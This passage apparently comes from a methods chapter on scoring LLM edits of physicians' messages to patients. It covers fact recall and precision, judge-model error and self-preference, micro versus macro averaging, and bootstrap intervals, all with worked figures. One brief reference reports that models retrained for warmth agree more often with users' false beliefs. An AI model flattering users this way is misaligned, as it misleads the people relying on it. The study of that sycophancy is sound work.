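In Luo and colleagues' study, Gemini flagged 191 of the physicians' 934 facts as missing from Llama's edits, which gives a recall of 743/934, or 0.80. Two machine learning scientists checked these flags and confirmed 139. The other 52 were mostly facts that Llama had reworded without changing their meaning. Counting those 52 as kept raises recall to (743 + 52)/934, or 0.85.

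The scientists also confirmed 219 of the 262 facts that Gemini had flagged as added. Removing the 43 wrong flags raises precision from 0.79 (968/1,230) to 0.82 (1,011/1,230). (The study's results table gives 260 additions instead of 262, which makes no practical difference.) Gemini apparently flagged some acceptable paraphrases as additions, whereas GPT-4o in Munnangi and colleagues' test accepted too many unsupported facts.

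But the scientists checked only the facts that had failed, so the corrected recall of 0.85 assumes that Gemini was right about all 743 facts it accepted as kept. If it was wrong about 52 of them, or 7%, the two kinds of error would cancel out and recall would return to 0.80. In Munnangi and colleagues' test, 13.7% of the facts that GPT-4o accepted were unsupported. At that rate, recall would be 0.74. That error rate comes from another model judging other texts, so 0.74 isn't an estimate of Llama's real recall, but it shows that the true figure could be lower than the original score as well as higher. Checking a random sample of the accepted facts would have narrowed the range.

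A judge model can miss many errors even when most of its flags are confirmed. In Munnangi and colleagues' test, 87.8% of GPT-4o's rejections were correct, which is better than either result in Luo and colleagues' audit. But GPT-4o still accepted about 110 of the roughly 313 unsupported facts.

The audit also covered only Llama's edits, even though Gemini was both the judge and the best-scoring editor. If Gemini recognises its own paraphrases more easily than another model's, it will wrongly flag fewer facts in its own edits. That can't explain its whole lead in recall, because Llama's corrected 0.85 is still below Gemini's uncorrected 0.92. Gemini could also have failed to flag facts missing from its own edits, which the audit couldn't detect. A simple test would be to rescore all the edits with a judge from another model family.

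### Why fact recall starts from a list

An evaluator could skip the lists and ask a judge model whether a text contains errors or leaves anything out. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested how well this works for the notes that AI "scribes" write from medical consultations. Published audits of such notes find that omissions are the most common error.

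The researchers first corrected the reference notes against the transcripts, because the clinicians' notes contained errors. They then built 500 pairs of notes, each with a clean version and a copy containing one known error. In 298 pairs the copy omitted a fact established in the consultation, and in 202 it contained an added or altered fact.

Eight versions of a judge then read the transcripts and the notes. The versions differed in whether the prompt asked about completeness as well as accuracy, whether the model answered yes or no or gave a score out of ten, and whether it answered once or eight times. The researchers measured how often the flawed note scored lower than the matching clean note, counting ties as half, so 0.5 is chance. Across the eight versions, this rate was between 0.79 and 0.94 for added or altered content, but only between 0.50 and 0.63 for omissions. Two of the versions,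 run with a Gemini model instead of a GPT model, had a similar gap.

In practice, an evaluator doesn't have a clean version of the same note to compare against. When judging single notes, the two yes-or-no versions that asked about completeness flagged 40% to 42% of the notes with omissions, but they also flagged 32% of the clean notes. Changing the wording, taking several votes and using software to optimise the prompt didn't produce a usable detector either. Fox and colleagues explain that the model can check an added statement against the transcript, but an omission leaves no text to check. Physicians may not have the same weakness. In an earlier study that Fox and colleagues cite, physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught omissions about as often as other errors, though they caught only a quarter to a third of each.

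Fact recall avoids this problem by giving the judge model a list of specific facts to check. The model doesn't have to detect unprompted that a reply lacks advice about food, because "Take the ibuprofen with food" is already on the list. Fox and colleagues tested a similar procedure, in which one model listed the facts in the transcript without access to the note, and a judge model then marked each fact as present or absent. On 131 omissions set aside for testing, this procedure scored 0.79, while the best of the eight versions scored 0.53 to 0.65 across three runs.

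Asking for a separate verdict on each fact improved the result more than providing the list of facts did. When the researchers put the list in the prompt but still asked for one overall score, the result rose from 0.57 to 0.63. It reached 0.79 when they also asked for separate verdicts.

The comparison somewhat favours the list method, because Fox and colleagues had also built the test notes from lists of facts in the transcripts. However, a cruder method with entirely different prompts scored 0.80 on the same pairs, so the gain doesn't depend on their particular prompts. A physician reviewed ten notes on which a fuller version of the list method and the best of the eight judges disagreed, and agreed with the list method every time. The physician was one of the study's authors but didn't know which method had produced which verdict.

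The list method was worse at catching additions. It scored 0.65 on the 20 test pairs with added or altered content, since a list of facts from the transcript has no entry for content made up in the note. Fact precision does check such content, because its list comes from the generated text.

Averaging the verdicts into a single score makes omissions harder to detect. The fuller version of the method found 95.3% of the listed facts in clean notes and 92.9% in notes with an omission, because one missing fact out of about 38 hardly changes the average. With the cut-off set to flag 2.1% of clean notes by mistake, the average caught 7.6% of the notes with omissions. Using the same verdicts to flag every note that lacked a fact the system had graded as critical caught 20.6%, with the same false alarm rate.

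On the full set of notes, this rule caught 24.6% of the notes with omissions and flagged 2.7% of the clean ones. A single prompt that told the model to list the facts and check each one, with enough room to reason, caught 36.9% and flagged 6.2%. The prompt was also much cheaper, but it returned only a score, while the rule identified the missing fact.

The hardest omissions to catch were those where the fact still appeared elsewhere in the note. Nearly a third of the facts in the clean notes appeared in more than one place. When the researchers deleted the main statement but left another mention, the rule caught none of these omissions and the single prompt caught 4 of 57. A fact-level check should accept such a note, because the text still entails the fact. But a doctor who looks for a drug allergy under "Allergies" may not see it if the only mention is in the closing summary.

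Replies to patients can have the same problem. Suppose a generated reply reads, "Please wait six weeks before cycling, although many people feel ready after four." The judge model will probably mark the surgeon's six-week instruction as present, so recall won't change. The remark about four weeks counts as one unsupported addition, like the tip about the seat, even though it might persuade the patient to ride two weeks too early.

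## What the scores showed when models edited physicians' replies

All four models in Luo and colleagues' study lost some of the physicians' facts and added others. The table gives the counts for all 163 replies when the models used the simple prompt. These counts are not corrected for wrong flags.

| Editing model | Physicians' facts kept (of 934) | Fact recall | Facts in the edited replies | Facts with support in the physicians' replies | Unsupported additions | Fact precision | F1 |
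|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 855 | 0.92 | 1,194 | 1,081 | 113 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Llama-3.1 | 743 | 0.80 | 1,230 | 970 | 260 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Mistral-7B | 732 | 0.78 | 1,373 | 1,053 | 320 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Qwen3-14B | 744 | 0.80 | 1,429 | 1,074 | 355 | 0.75 | 0.77 |

The row for Qwen works out as follows:

Fact recall = 744 / 934 = 0.797, with 934 − 744 = 190 omissions

Fact precision = 1,074 / 1,429 = 0.752, with 1,429 − 1,074 = 355 unsupported additions

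F1 = 2 × 0.752 × 0.797 / (0.752 + 0.797) = 0.77

On average, Qwen's edits lost 1.2 of the physician's facts per reply and added 2.2 that the physician hadn't written. Gemini's edits lost 0.5 and added 0.7.

Llama and Qwen had nearly the same recall, keeping 743 and 744 facts, but Qwen made 95 more unsupported additions. A clinic where physicians approve every edit before it goes out would notice this difference, because the physicians would have to check each addition.

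The edited replies contained 28% to 53% more facts than the physicians' originals, but much of that growth wasn't new content. Gemini's edits had 260 more facts than the originals, and only 113 of their facts were unsupported by the originals. The rest of the growth must have come from repetition, fuller wording or splitting the text into smaller facts.

Luo and colleagues conclude from the similar F1 scores of Llama, Mistral and Qwen that a model's size alone makes little difference to how well it preserves facts. But their paper lists Llama at 8 billion parameters in the methods section and empathy results, and at 70 billion in the table of fact counts. The conclusion has some support if they used the 70-billion version, because the models then span a tenfold range of sizes. With the 8-billion version, the range is only 7 to 14 billion parameters, which is too narrow to show much. The models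 also come from different developers, so size isn't the only thing that varies.

### Short replies

Luo and colleagues divided the number of facts in each edited reply by the number in the original. The average ratio ranged from 1.45 for Gemini to 1.90 for Qwen when the original was under 200 characters, and was close to 1 when it was over 600. The researchers suggest that the models treat brief replies as incomplete and fill in what seems to be missing.

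Precision was also lower on short replies for three of the four models. Luo and colleagues sorted the replies into thirds by length, with the shortest third under 231 characters and the longest over 393. Llama, Mistral and Qwen scored 12 to 23 percentage points lower on the shortest third than on the longest. Mistral's precision, for example, was 0.65 on the shortest third and 0.88 on the longest. Gemini's stayed between 0.90 and 0.95 at every length.

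The figures don't quite establish their inference that these three models invent the most in brief replies, because a model that adds the same amount to every reply will also have lower precision on short ones. Mistral made 320 unsupported additions in 163 replies, about two per reply. Two additions give a precision of 3/5, or 0.60, in a reply with three supported facts, and 12/14, or 0.86, in a reply with twelve. These numbers are close to Mistral's actual scores, so Mistral may have added about as much to long replies as to short ones. Two extra facts also raise the ratio of facts more in a reply with three facts than in one with twelve. The rule for replies without medical facts probably lowers the short-reply scores further, because such replies tend to be short and a single added tip gives them a precision of 0.

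Settling the matter would require the number of unsupported additions per reply at each length. Gemini's stable precision is more informative. To keep precision at 0.90 on replies with four supported facts, a model can add less than half an unsupported fact per reply on average, so Gemini must have added fairly few unsupported facts to short replies.

*Errors in AI-Transformed Patient-Centered Mental Health Documentation Written by Psychiatrists* (Ozkara Menekseoglu, Weibezahl and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem with terse originals. The researchers had GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrite 63 psychiatric notes from German outpatient clinics in empathetic language that patients could follow, and the average note grew from 88 to 122 words. One original briefly noted that the patient's family doctor was going on vacation, and the rewrite added that this "may impact their ongoing care". Another read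 "Rp. for Escitalopram 20mg n3", where "n3" is a package size, but the model turned it into a prescription for 20 mg three times a day.

Three psychiatrists counted 134 errors in 20 of the rewritten notes. The most common was speculation, with 55 cases across 19 notes. The psychiatrists' agreement was modest, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.64. They found no omissions, but a strict entailment check might well have found some. For example, where a psychiatrist had written "No suicidality", the model wrote that the patient did not express suicidal thoughts. The three psychiatrists classed this as a misinterpretation, because the original also rules out suicidal intentions and behaviour. Since the new sentence doesn't entail the old one, fact recall would count the original fact as lost.

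### Asking for more empathy

Luo and colleagues also had Gemini edit the replies using versions of the simple prompt that asked for three levels of empathy: "Empathic", "High Empathic" and "Extreme Empathic". Recall stayed about the same, but precision fell from 0.91 at the first level to 0.80 at the second and 0.78 at the third. The average ratio of edited to original facts rose from 1.45 to 2.24 and then to 2.41.

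F1 alone would show that the edits had got worse, but not how. The table assumes a recall of 0.92 throughout and adds a hypothetical set of edits with precision and recall swapped.

| Edits | Fact recall | Fact precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard empathy | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Extreme empathy | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| Imaginary edits that lose facts instead | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.84 |

The extreme and imaginary edits both have an F1 of 0.84, but the extreme edits omit about 75 of the physicians' 934 facts, while the imaginary edits omit about 205. A physician can delete an unwanted sentence from an extreme edit, but has to remember what the original said to repair an imaginary one.

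Even precision understates how much the model added, because the total number of facts also grew. At the standard level, 113 of Gemini's 1,194 facts were unsupported. If the total grew by the average ratio, the extreme edits would contain about 1,980 facts, and at a precision of 0.78 about 440 would be unsupported. That is nearly four times as many as at the standard level, while precision fell by 13 points. The estimate is rough and may be too high, because an average of ratios gives short replies a lot of weight. Luo and colleagues also report 1.45 as Gemini's average for short replies alone.

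Other researchers disagree about whether warmth itself makes models less accurate. The University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (2026) describes a study in *Nature* in which researchers retrained five models to sound warmer. The warmer versions made more factual errors and agreed more often with users' false beliefs. Luo and colleagues cite an earlier version of that study as a reason to prompt a model for empathy instead of retraining it.

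In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) argue that the retraining causes much of the loss in accuracy. They trained three models on ordinary ChatGPT conversations with no added warmth, and accuracy often fell as much as it did with warm versions of the same conversations. This objection doesn't apply to Luo and colleagues' result, since they changed only the prompt. But Shi and colleagues tested prompts too, and the effects varied with the model and the task. A prompt asking for warmth everywhere lowered GPT-4o-mini's score on trivia questions from 73% to 62%. The same prompt raised Llama-3.1-8B's score on school mathematics from 39% to 65% but lowered its score on medical reasoning from 43% to 22%. Luo and colleagues tested the three levels of empathy only on Gemini, so another model might respond differently.

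Shi and colleagues also mostly counted wrong answers, whereas the unsupported additions that lower fact precision may be true.

### The stricter prompt

After a clinical expert read the first edits and found speculation and factual errors in them, Luo and colleagues wrote the refined prompt. It forbids the model to:

- introduce or infer medical facts, conditions or diagnoses that the physician did not state
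- add follow-up recommendations or next steps that are not in the original
- add advice, warnings or treatment instructions
- give false reassurance or sound overconfident
- introduce needless doubt, fear or alarming language

The model must also keep the reply at roughly its original length, maintain the physician's professional tone, preserve the sentence structure where possible, and change only what it must to make the reply warmer. It must convey empathy through tone and acknowledgment, not medical content.

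Almost all of these rules are aimed at additions. The prompt includes general instructions to preserve meaning and accuracy, but no instruction to keep every one of the physician's facts, although Llama, Mistral and Qwen each lost about a fifth of them. The limit on length could even lower recall, because a sentence of sympathy leaves less room for facts. On the 14 general questions where Luo and colleagues scored the refined prompt for facts, recall and precision were both slightly higher than with the simple prompt. They did not score it on all 163 replies, or with Llama, Mistral or Qwen, where improvement was most needed.

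The stricter prompt seems to reduce warmth only a little. Luo and colleagues used two models, Qwen3 and Llama-3, to judge which of two replies was more empathetic or whether they were equal. Both judges rated the refined edits more empathetic than the physicians' originals in over 90% of cases, whichever model did the editing. Luo and colleagues also write that the judges consistently rated the refined edits less empathetic than the simple ones, but their results are more mixed. For Gemini's edits, the Llama judge rated the simple version more empathetic in 65% of pairs and the refined version in 28%. The Qwen judge favored the simple version in 17% and the refined version in 28%, and rated most of the rest as ties. Neither judge is a very good guide to what patients think, since their alignment scores with three prostate cancer patients were only 0.55 and 0.57.

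Models don't always obey a prohibition in a prompt. Ozkara Menekseoglu and colleagues told their model to include only information stated explicitly in the note, but speculation was still its most common error. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked models to correct only the grammar of essays people wrote in 2021, but the edits still changed the meaning significantly. Evaluators therefore have to score the edits a strict prompt produces rather than assume that precision will be high.

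### How far the results reach

The replies all came from one hospital, and advice after a prostatectomy covers a fairly narrow set of subjects, such as test results, exercise and recovery. Models might remove different facts when editing replies about a change of insulin dose or a child's fever. Luo and colleagues say they want to test other specialties.

The models are also old, and three were open models that were never among the strongest. Newer models probably lose less. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) had 19 models make a complicated change to a document and then reverse it, and compared the result with the original. After one round trip, GPT-4o scored 46%, GPT 5.4 scored 94% and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 97%. Errors accumulated, and after ten round trips the three best models had lost a quarter of the content on average. A patient's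 message needs only one edit and is far shorter than these documents, so the figures for one round trip are more relevant.

Barone, Di Serio and colleagues (2026), in *Can "AI" be a Doctor?*, come closer to the same task. They had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two older models rewrite medical answers more warmly, then measured how similar each version was to the original by comparing numerical representations of each text's overall meaning. Average scores ranged from 0.84 to 0.93. Barone and colleagues acknowledge that this measure misses wrong doses and omitted details. It also gives the same score if the original and the edit are swapped, so it can't separate omissions from additions. The older model Mixtral scored higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which may mean only that it changed less of the wording.

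Using Gemini as the only judge of facts remains a problem, because models tend to favour their own output. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 questions from physicians and then rank all the answers without seeing which model had written each one. Every model, including two from the Gemini family, ranked its own answers higher than the other seven models did, by an average of 1.2 places out of eight.

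Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, studied yes-or-no verdicts on single criteria, which are much closer to deciding whether a text entails one fact than rankings of whole answers are. GPT-5 was the most biased of their twelve judges on a medical benchmark. When an answer failed a criterion, GPT-5 was about 1.5 times as likely to pass it by mistake if the answer was its own. Several other judges were harder on their own answers than on those of unrelated models. Pombal and colleagues had no true verdicts for this benchmark, so they used a majority vote of five models instead.

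A bias as large as GPT-5's could account for part of Gemini's lead, but probably not all of it. Gemini flagged 9.5% of the facts in its own edits as unsupported, compared with 21% in Llama's. If both models edited equally well, a judge with GPT-5's bias would produce this gap only if it missed half of the unsupported facts in Llama's edits and more than three-quarters of those in its own, according to a rough calculation that ignores wrong flags. In Munnangi and colleagues' test, GPT-4o missed about 35% of unsupported facts.

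## Averaging over many responses

An evaluation usually covers many responses, so the evaluator has to combine the results into one score. The figures for the 163 edited replies in the previous section come from pooling all the facts before dividing. Scoring each reply separately and then averaging the scores is just as reasonable, but it can rank the same two systems in the opposite order.

### Counting facts or counting replies

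Take N pairs of responses. In pair i, the reference response has nᵢ facts, and the generated response keeps kᵢ of them. The generated response has mᵢ facts, and the reference response supports sᵢ of them. The micro average pools the facts of all pairs:

Micro recall = (k₁ + k₂ + … + k_N) / (n₁ + n₂ + … + n_N)

Micro precision = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_N) / (m₁ + m₂ + … + m_N)

The macro average scores each pair first and then takes the mean:

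Macro recall = (k₁/n₁ + k₂/n₂ + … + k_N/n_N) / N

Macro precision = (s₁/m₁ + s₂/m₂ + … + s_N/m_N) / N

Micro recall is the probability that a fact picked at random from all the reference responses also appears in the corresponding generated response. Macro recall is the average of the recall scores for each response, so every response counts equally, however many facts its reference contains.

Suppose three physicians' replies hold 20, 2 and 2 facts, and two systems edit them:

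| Physician's reply | Facts | System A keeps | Recall of A | System B keeps | Recall of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20 | 19 | 0.95 | 8 | 0.40 |
| Second | 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 2 | 1.00 |
| Third | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1.00 |
| Micro average | 24 | 20 | 0.83 | 12 | 0.50 |
| Macro average | | | 0.48 | | 0.80 |

System A has much higher micro recall than System B but much lower macro recall. A clinic that chose by the micro average would pick A, although two of the three patients would be better off with B.

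Each patient reads only one reply, so the macro average is usually closer to what patients experience. The micro average better estimates workload. If micro precision is 0.75, a physician reviewing the edits has to deal with one unsupported fact in every four, whichever replies they appear in. The macro average gives more weight to facts in shorter replies, so a fact in a two-fact reply counts ten times as much as one in a twenty-fact reply. Cahoon and colleagues report average recall for questions about hospital charts, and their reference answers range from 1 fact to 21, with a median of 5. If each answer counts equally, the only fact in the shortest answer has as much weight as all 21 facts in the longest.

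Statisticians face the same choice in trials that assign whole hospitals or schools to a treatment. In *Estimands in cluster-randomized trials*, Kahan, Li and colleagues (2022) describe a hypothetical trial with three groups of 10 people, where the treatment effect is 5, and three groups of 100, where it is 1. The average effect is 1.4 per person and 3 per group. They advise researchers to decide which average they want before choosing a method, because a switch made for technical reasons can change the question without anyone noticing. This could easily happen with fact recall, where researchers may be tempted to report only the micro average because pooling the facts avoids dividing by zero when a reply has no facts.

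### Where the difference comes from

The gap between the two averages depends on whether replies with more facts get higher scores. Write rᵢ = kᵢ/nᵢ for the recall of reply i. The covariance of fact count and recall is

Cov(n, r) = mean of (n × r) − (mean of n) × (mean of r)

Since nᵢ × rᵢ is just kᵢ, the number of facts kept, this rearranges to

mean of k = (mean of n) × (mean of r) + Cov(n, r)

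The mean of r is macro recall, and the mean of k divided by the mean of n is micro recall. Dividing both sides by the mean of n therefore gives

Micro recall = macro recall + Cov(n, r) / (mean of n)

For system A, the mean fact count is 8 and macro recall is 0.483. The fact counts differ from their mean by 12, −6 and −6, and the recalls differ from theirs by 0.467, 0.017 and −0.483. Multiplying these in pairs gives 5.6, −0.1 and 2.9, which average 2.8. The formula then gives 0.483 + 2.8/8 = 0.833, the micro recall in the table. For system B the covariance is −2.4, so micro recall is 0.80 − 0.30 = 0.50. (The covariance here divides by N. Many statistics programs divide by N − 1, which makes the identity slightly wrong for large samples and badly wrong for three replies.)

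The same identity holds for precision if the number of generated facts, m, replaces n. This makes micro precision harder to compare across systems. All systems share the same reference facts, so a reply's weight in micro recall is the same for every system. Micro precision gives more weight to replies in which a system generated more facts, so a system can raise its score by stating more facts where it is accurate and fewer where it is not.

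Writing the covariance as a correlation shows when a gap can be large:

Micro − macro = correlation of fact count and score × standard deviation of the scores × (standard deviation of the fact counts / mean fact count)

If any one of these three factors is small, the gap is small too.

### A small gap on 163 replies

Luo and colleagues found that the micro and macro averages differed by at most 0.03 for each of the four models that edited physicians' replies. They take this as a sign of consistent performance "regardless of individual response complexity", but the identity doesn't support that reading.

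Take Mistral, whose precision was 0.65 on the shortest third of the replies and 0.88 on the longest. Suppose it was 0.78 on the middle third, and that the edits in the three groups held 5, 8 and 11 facts each. These last four numbers are made up for illustration, although their average of 8 facts is close to the real 8.4 in Mistral's edits. Then

Macro precision = (0.65 + 0.78 + 0.88) / 3 = 0.77

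Micro precision = (5 × 0.65 + 8 × 0.78 + 11 × 0.88) / 24 = 0.80

The gap is only 0.03, although precision is 23 points lower for the shortest replies than for the longest. Fact count and precision have a correlation above 0.99 in this example. But the standard deviation of the precisions is 0.09, and that of the fact counts is 31% of their mean, so the product of the three factors is small.

If the fact counts varied more widely than this, the same drop would produce a larger gap. A gap of 0.03 therefore limits how strongly the scores can depend on length, but only loosely, so results on short replies could still be poor.

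Even when the mean score equals the score calculated from pooled counts, individual scores can also vary for reasons unrelated to length. *Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization* compared summaries by Llama-3.3-70B with physicians' summaries of 200 hospital stays. One of its scores divides the content the two summaries share by their combined content, counting only facts that earlier notes in the chart support. The mean score over the stays was 0.255, and the pooled fact counts also give a score of 0.255. Yet a quarter of the stays scored below 0.190 and another quarter above 0.307.

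### The 14 general questions

The averages differ much more in a smaller comparison from the study of edited replies. On the 14 general medical questions, Luo and colleagues compared the edits Gemini made with the refined and simple prompts to answers it wrote without seeing the physician's reply.

| How Gemini produced the reply | Micro recall | Macro recall | Micro precision | Macro precision | Micro F1 | Macro F1 |
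|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refined editing | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Simple editing | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| Direct generation | 0.39 | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.32 |

(The study gives a single precision of 0.40 for direct generation, which fits both of its F1 scores.)

Direct generation scores far below editing on either average, partly because the model could not know what the physician would choose to write. For all three methods, macro-averaged recall is 6 to 12 points lower than micro-averaged recall, so by the identity, recall tended to be lower for replies with fewer physician facts.

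With 14 replies, each contributes 1/14 of the macro average, or about 7 points. A single failure can therefore account for the whole gap under refined editing, since 13/14 is 0.93.

One possible cause is the rule for replies without medical facts, which gives a pair 0 for both recall and precision when only one text has facts. If one physician's reply contained no facts and Gemini's edit added some, that pair alone would lower macro recall by 7 points without changing micro recall. This is a guess based on the numbers, and Luo and colleagues do not give this explanation.

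The guess also doesn't fit perfectly. A micro recall of 0.99 means that the edits lost at least one fact, which would pull macro recall slightly below 13/14. Macro recall would still round to 0.93 only if the lost fact came from a reply with at least 20 facts, and the average reply in the study had 5.7. A simpler possibility is that one physician's reply had a single fact and the edit lost it. At 5.7 facts per reply, the 14 replies would have about 80 facts, so losing that one would give a micro recall of 79/80, or about 0.99, and a macro recall of exactly 13/14.

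For simple editing, the rule can explain only part of the gap. If two pairs had scored 0, macro precision could have been at most 12/14, or 0.86. It was 0.92, so the rule applied to at most one pair. The lost facts must also have come mainly from short replies. A micro recall of 0.95 means that about four of 80 facts were lost. Spread over replies of average length, those losses would lower macro recall by about 5 points, but it was 16 points short of perfect.

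Luo and colleagues summarise the refined results as "93–99% factual preservation". The two figures are the macro and micro averages over the same 14 replies, not the range of individual scores. At least one reply must have scored 0.93 or less, and it could have scored 0.

### Replies without medical facts

The rule affects the two averages differently:

| Which text has facts | Effect on the micro averages | Scores that enter the macro averages |
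|---|---|---|
| Only the reference response | All its facts count as lost; precision doesn't change | Recall 0, precision 0 |
| Only the generated response | Recall doesn't change; all its facts count as unsupported | Recall 0, precision 0 |
| Neither | No change | Recall 1, precision 1 |

Half of the zeros are justified. Recall should be 0 when a generated reply drops everything the physician wrote, and precision should be 0 when the reply consists only of additions. The other zeros are just placeholders for divisions by zero. The scores of 1 in the last row are also questionable, because adding twenty thank-you messages to a test set can raise both macro scores without testing how the system handles medical content.

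*Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization* treats a score with a zero denominator as undefined and leaves it out of the average. For fact recall and fact precision, this rule would exclude a pair from macro recall if the reference has no facts, and from macro precision if the generated response has none. Little information is lost, because the other score still reflects the failure. For example, if the physician's reply contained no facts and the model added a tip, recall would be undefined, but precision would be 0.

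Excluding replies with undefined scores can mislead an evaluator who compares systems on precision. Recall excludes the same questions for every system because the reference texts are the same, but precision excludes questions where the system's own reply contains no facts. If a system answers the hardest questions with only sympathy, its average precision covers only the easier ones. The evaluator can guard against this by comparing precision only on questions where both systems' replies contain facts, and by reporting how many replies from each system contain none.

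### Two kinds of macro F1

An evaluator can compute macro F1 by taking the harmonic mean of macro precision and macro recall, or by averaging the F1 scores of the individual replies. The two results can differ widely. Suppose one reply has a precision of 1.0 and a recall of 0.2, and another a precision of 0.2 and a recall of 1.0. Macro precision and macro recall are both 0.6, so the first method gives 0.60. Each reply has an F1 of 0.33, so the second method gives 0.33.

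The second method never gives a higher number than the first, because good precision in one reply can't make up for bad precision in another. It is therefore a better match for a patient who receives only one of the replies. Luo and colleagues seem to have used the first method. In the table above, simple editing has a macro precision of 0.92 and a macro recall of 0.84. Their harmonic mean is 0.88, which is the macro F1 reported.

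*A Dataset for Addressing Patient's Information Needs* (Soni and Demner-Fushman, 2025) uses the second method. Its dataset, ArchEHR-QA, pairs patients' questions about a hospital stay with numbered sentences from clinical notes. A model answers each question and cites the sentences it relied on, and precision and recall compare those citations with the sentences that clinicians marked as essential. The units are whole sentences rather than atomic facts, but the averaging works the same way. In one set-up, Llama 3 had a macro precision of 74.2% and a macro recall of 38.6%. The harmonic mean of these is 50.8%, but the reported macro F1 is 47.3%.

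The same study contains a real reversal like the one between systems A and B. When the models received only a preselected set of note sentences, Llama 3 had the higher macro F1 (43.9% against 41.7% for Mixtral), but Mixtral had the higher micro F1 (42.2% against 40.6%). The averages differ even more on precision, where Mixtral ranked last of ten systems by macro average and fourth by micro average. By the identity, Mixtral's citations were more accurate in the answers where it cited more sentences.

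Soni and Demner-Fushman note that macro F1 was generally higher than micro F1 and interpret this as consistent performance across cases. But a higher macro average only means that cases with fewer sentences to find or cite tended to score better. Another group of researchers inferred consistency from a small gap between the two averages. Determining whether performance is consistent requires the scores of the individual replies.

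A 2026 contest built on this dataset used micro F1 as the official score for evidence selection, according to *Yale-DM-Lab at ArchEHR-QA 2026* (2026). Arvan, Haeri and colleagues (2026) took third place in that task with 62.9% on 47 test cases, and their paper, *UIC-AIHealth4All at ArchEHR-QA 2026*, reports only micro averages for it. That score could come from 47 mediocre selections or from a mix of excellent and useless ones.

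Some tables mix the two averages. In *TaxoBench*, Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI research agents could find the papers that experts cite in survey articles. They explain in an appendix that recall in their main table is a micro average, precision is a macro average, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. They confirmed this by computing recall in six ways and checking which version reproduced the published column. Mixing the averages made little difference here, though it would have mattered a great deal with systems A and B. The best agent's recall was 20.9% on the micro average and 22.1% on the macro average, and the seven agents ranked in the same order on both.

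In automatic medical coding, where a model assigns diagnosis codes to hospital documents, "macro" usually refers to an average over the codes instead. *Can GPT-3.5 Generate and Code Discharge Summaries?* (Falis, Gema and colleagues, 2024) computes F1 for each code and then takes the mean, so a rare diagnosis counts as much as a common one like high blood pressure. This macro F1 measures how well the model does on a typical code, and the model could do much better or worse on a typical patient.

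### How certain the averages are

The 163 physician replies in the study of edited replies contain 934 facts, but facts in the same reply often fail together. A model that cuts a physician's last paragraph loses every fact in it, and a single misreading of a message may make several facts wrong. If each fact survived or failed independently, the 95% margin of error for Llama's micro recall of 0.80 would be about 0.03 in either direction. In the extreme case, where each reply keeps all its facts or loses them all, the effective sample size would be at most 163, and the margin would be at least 0.06. The right figure is probably between the two.

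A bootstrap that resamples whole replies takes care of this:

1. Draw 163 replies at random from the 163, putting each one back after it is drawn, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
2. Keep all the facts of every reply drawn, and recompute the micro and macro averages.
3. Repeat this thousands of times.
4. Take the range that holds the middle 95% of the results.

The total number of facts changes from draw to draw, so the denominator of the micro average must be recomputed for each draw. *ObGynLongBench* (2026), a benchmark of medical decisions based on long patient records, gives the formulas for a pooled score of this kind and resamples whole patients. *Linguistic Blind Spots in Clinical Decision Extraction* (2026) measures recall of short passages in clinical notes. It resamples whole documents because resampling passages individually would make the result look too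 certain when several come from the same note.

The effect of grouping on confidence intervals depends on how alike the results within a group are. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), which compares research proposals written by language models, has 1,200 comparisons in 200 groups of six. Resampling whole groups made the confidence intervals 11% to 27% wider than resampling single comparisons did, but the ranking of the models stayed the same in all 10,000 draws. The effect can be much larger when a model answers the same question several times. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, cites a finding by Miller (2024) that standard errors can then be more than three times as large as those researchers usually report.

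Replies can also belong to larger groups. The 508 questions that Cahoon and colleagues use come from the charts of only 68 patients, and a long or disorganised chart could worsen every answer about that patient. In such cases the evaluator should resample patients, keeping each patient's questions together, as *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026) does when it tests whether two systems differ.

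Fourteen replies are a small sample, however the error bars are calculated. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against the standard formula, which relies on the central limit theorem, when a test has fewer than a few hundred items. The bootstrap can also be unreliable with so few replies. If 13 replies had perfect recall and one had 0, more than a third of the bootstrap draws would leave out the failed reply and show perfect recall. The 95% interval would run from 0.79 to 1.00, which includes the 0.84 for simple editing.

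Comparing the two prompts reply by reply would be more informative, because both were used to edit the same 14 originals and some originals are harder to edit. The evaluator would use the same draw for both prompts and calculate the difference in scores each time. *Beyond Detection* (2026), a test of models that defend people against online manipulation, uses the same draws across models. It also drops any draw in which a score has a zero denominator, which can easily happen with subgroups of a small sample.

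None of these intervals accounts for mistakes by the judge model. If the judge wrongly accepts a third of the missing facts, it will do so in every draw, so a larger sample will only narrow the interval around the wrong number.

### What to report

Researchers should report the number of replies, the number of facts on each side, and both averages for recall and precision, with an interval from resampling replies or patients. They should also explain how they computed F1, how they treated replies without facts, and how many such replies there were. Most of this takes a sentence or two. Publishing the fact counts for each reply would let anyone recompute the rest, and these counts contain no private information.

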